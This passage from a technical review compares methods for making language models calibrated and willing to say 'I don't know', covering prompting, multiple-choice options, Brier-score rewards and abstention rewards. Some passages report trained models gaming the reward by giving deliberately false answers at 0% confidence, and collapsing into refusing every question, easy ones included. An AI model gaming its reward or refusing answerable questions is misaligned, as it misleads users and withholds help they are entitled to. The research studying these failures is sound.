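| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Cutoff on stated confidence | 71% | 33% | 85% |
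| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission to say "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Cutoff on stated confidence | 45% | 57% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 81% |

For every 100 questions, I-CALM cut GPT-5 mini's wrong answers from about 52 to 20, but it also cut right answers from 45 to 36. The model abstained on 44 questions, about nine of which it could have answered correctly.

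The cutoff in the table keeps the same number of answers as I-CALM, choosing those with the highest stated confidence. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM's abstentions were 28.7% better targeted than the cutoff's. That figure averages the percentage changes for the three models, and Llama accounts for most of it. Targeting was 78% better for Llama and 16% better for Gemini, but 8% worse for GPT-5 mini.

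I-CALM also improved calibration, though Llama's remained poor, with an ECE of 0.45. GPT-5 mini's ECE, counting its forced guesses, was 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the answers used with the cutoff.

The models don't seem to use the point values to calculate whether to answer. All three were right on fewer than 70% of the questions they chose to answer, so each would have scored higher by always abstaining. GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.34 points per question, compared with 0.40 for always abstaining. Zong and colleagues also tried extreme point values, apparently without the five principles. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 left the error rate among GPT-5 mini's answers practically unchanged, at 42% and 43%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model still gave about two thirds of the right answers it could produce.

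The announced reward for abstaining works more like a hint to be careful than a rule the model applies. Asking the model for its confidence limits this caution, and without that request GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions. The method's only drawbacks are a longer prompt and the correct answers it withholds, since the second stage is needed only for testing.

### Listing alternative answers

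A model may be less sure of an answer once it has considered the alternatives. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested a version of this idea on SimpleQA. GPT-4o mini wrote three plausible wrong answers to each question, and the tested model received these and the correct answer in random order.

| Model | Accuracy, open question | Accuracy, with options | ECE, open question | ECE, with options |
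|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |

Multiple-choice answering is still closed-book, but it is no longer open-ended. The prompt includes the right answer, and someone has to know it to write the options, so the method can't help a user who doesn't know the answer.

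The models' confidence does not seem to have fallen much either. Accuracy plus ECE gives a rough upper bound on average confidence. For GPT-4 Turbo, this bound was 82% both with and without the answer options, and for the two smaller models it fell by only about four points with them. Most of the improvement came from accuracy rising toward already high confidence. The options led GPT-4o to correct 1,569 wrong answers, but also to change 137 right answers to wrong ones.

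An open-ended alternative is to have the model list several guesses of its own, with a probability for each, as Tian and colleagues did in 2023. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues tried this on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025). Compared with having the model state one answer and one confidence, it lowered ECE from 0.35 to 0.16 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.67, but accuracy was three points lower.

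### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can make accurate confidence part of the goal. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence q, then rewarded it with

R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

Here 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second subtracts the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

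E[R] = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

For a given answer, the expected score is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, and it is then p². Since p² rises with p, a model scores best by choosing the most likely answer and reporting its true probability. If a model gives Florence a 60% chance of being a composer's birthplace and Rome 30%, "Florence, 60%" scores 0.36 on average, compared with 0.09 for "Rome, 30%" and about 0.24 for "Florence, 95%".

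Without the first term, the model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously false answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

The choice of scoring rule matters for the same reason. If the log score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get a higher reward, 0. In a toy task with highly uncertain outcomes, a model trained with this reward gave an invalid answer nearly every time. This did not happen on real questions, where accuracy was only slightly lower than with the Brier score.

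Even the Brier version barely rewards improvement on very hard questions, since raising p from 1% to 2% raises the expected reward only from 0.0001 to 0.0004. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, make the reward rise faster at low p by giving correctness a larger weight than the Brier term.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Their model first writes an answer, and training changes only how it generates its confidence in that fixed answer, as a whole number from 0 to 10. They can use the log score safely because the model can't increase its reward by changing its answer.

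Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions that came with paragraphs of text, so their main results aren't closed-book. But they also tested the model on SimpleQA and TriviaQA without documents. The first two rows below compare training for correctness alone with training on the combined reward. The other rows compare Llama 3 8B before and after Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained it on closed-book TriviaQA questions.

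| Test | Study | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Damani | 12.4% → 12.1% | 0.88 → 0.34 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | Damani | 62.2% → 60.8% | 0.38 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
| TriviaQA, same source as the training questions | Bani-Harouni | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| MedQA (medical exams, multiple choice) | Bani-Harouni | 50.7% → 51.6% | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
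| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | Bani-Harouni | 68.6% → 71.6% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

Accuracy hardly changed (the gain on CommonsenseQA is within the margin of error). Unlike temperature scaling, this training also improved AUROC on every test, so the models' confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

The gains shrink on unfamiliar questions. On SimpleQA, the model trained on the combined reward had a Brier score of 0.24, worse than the 0.11 it would have scored by stating 12% confidence every time. *CALIBER* (2026), which trained models on mathematics, reports a similar limit. Its method had the best calibration on TriviaQA and GPQA's science questions, but the paper describes SimpleQA as a more extreme shift from the training data that needs separate interpretation.

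Most of the extra computation goes into training. Each run by Bani-Harouni and colleagues took seven days on one graphics processor, though the finished model adds only a few tokens to its answer. Damani and colleagues' model also writes an analysis of its doubts, which roughly doubled the length of its replies on unfamiliar test sets, from 142 tokens to 300. Omitting the analysis cut the length to 179 tokens but raised the average ECE on those sets from 0.21 to 0.26.

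### Rewarding abstention

Training can also reward "I don't know" directly. A common scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared it with a right-or-wrong reward and with a scheme of their own. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with these results on held-out questions from the same set:

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
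|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, told to abstain when unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Fixed reward (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

The fixed reward eliminated most wrong answers, but the model also gave fewer right ones than before training. In some runs it abstained on every question. Gao and colleagues trace this to how the training method compares a group of attempts at the same question. If the model answers wrongly six times and abstains twice, training reinforces abstaining, even if the model could have found the answer with more tries. Most groups are like this early in training. Once the model abstains on every attempt, all the rewards are equal and it stops learning.

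KARL rewards abstention only if none of the model's attempts at a question is right. Otherwise, abstaining gets the same score as a wrong answer. In the first stage, half of the training questions also use the plain right-or-wrong reward, so that the model learns to recall more before it learns to abstain.

Gao and colleagues emphasize that KARL increased accuracy by four points while reducing wrong answers. But the right-or-wrong reward increased accuracy by nearly 18 points, so learning to abstain left accuracy about 14 points lower than with that reward. KARL's advantage also depends on the model. For Qwen2.5 7B on the same questions, correct minus wrong answers was higher with the fixed reward (6.8) than with KARL (2.1).

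The tendency to abstain carried over to other questions. On TriviaQA, KARL cut Llama's wrong answers from 27.1% to 8.6% and its right answers from 71.6% to 67.9%. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5% and right answers rose by about two points. The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

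Che and colleagues give a mathematical account of why a model can slide into refusing everything. Let P be the probability that it answers, and v the internal score that sets it, with P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−v)). In their simplest case, training changes v at the rate

P(1 − P) × [expected points from answering − β(v − v₀)]

The β term pulls the model back toward its original score v₀. Developers often add such a term to keep training from changing a model too much. But the factor P(1 − P) approaches zero as P does, which weakens this pull along with the other terms. If each question had its own v, the model would still learn to answer the questions it knows. In a real model, however, questions share the parameters that determine v, so training on hard questions can also lower v for easy ones.

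To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of questions where answering every one would lose points. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01, though the model was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer them. This probability did not fall when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it fell just as fast and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

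Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training, reward correctness and accurate confidence together, and apply a confidence cutoff only when the model is in use. A developer can then choose a strict cutoff for medical questions and a loose one for trivia without retraining the model. Trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the test questions and was right on 94%, with a Brier score of 0.05. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal state with a separate probe, and have not tested whether the model could state it equally well in words.
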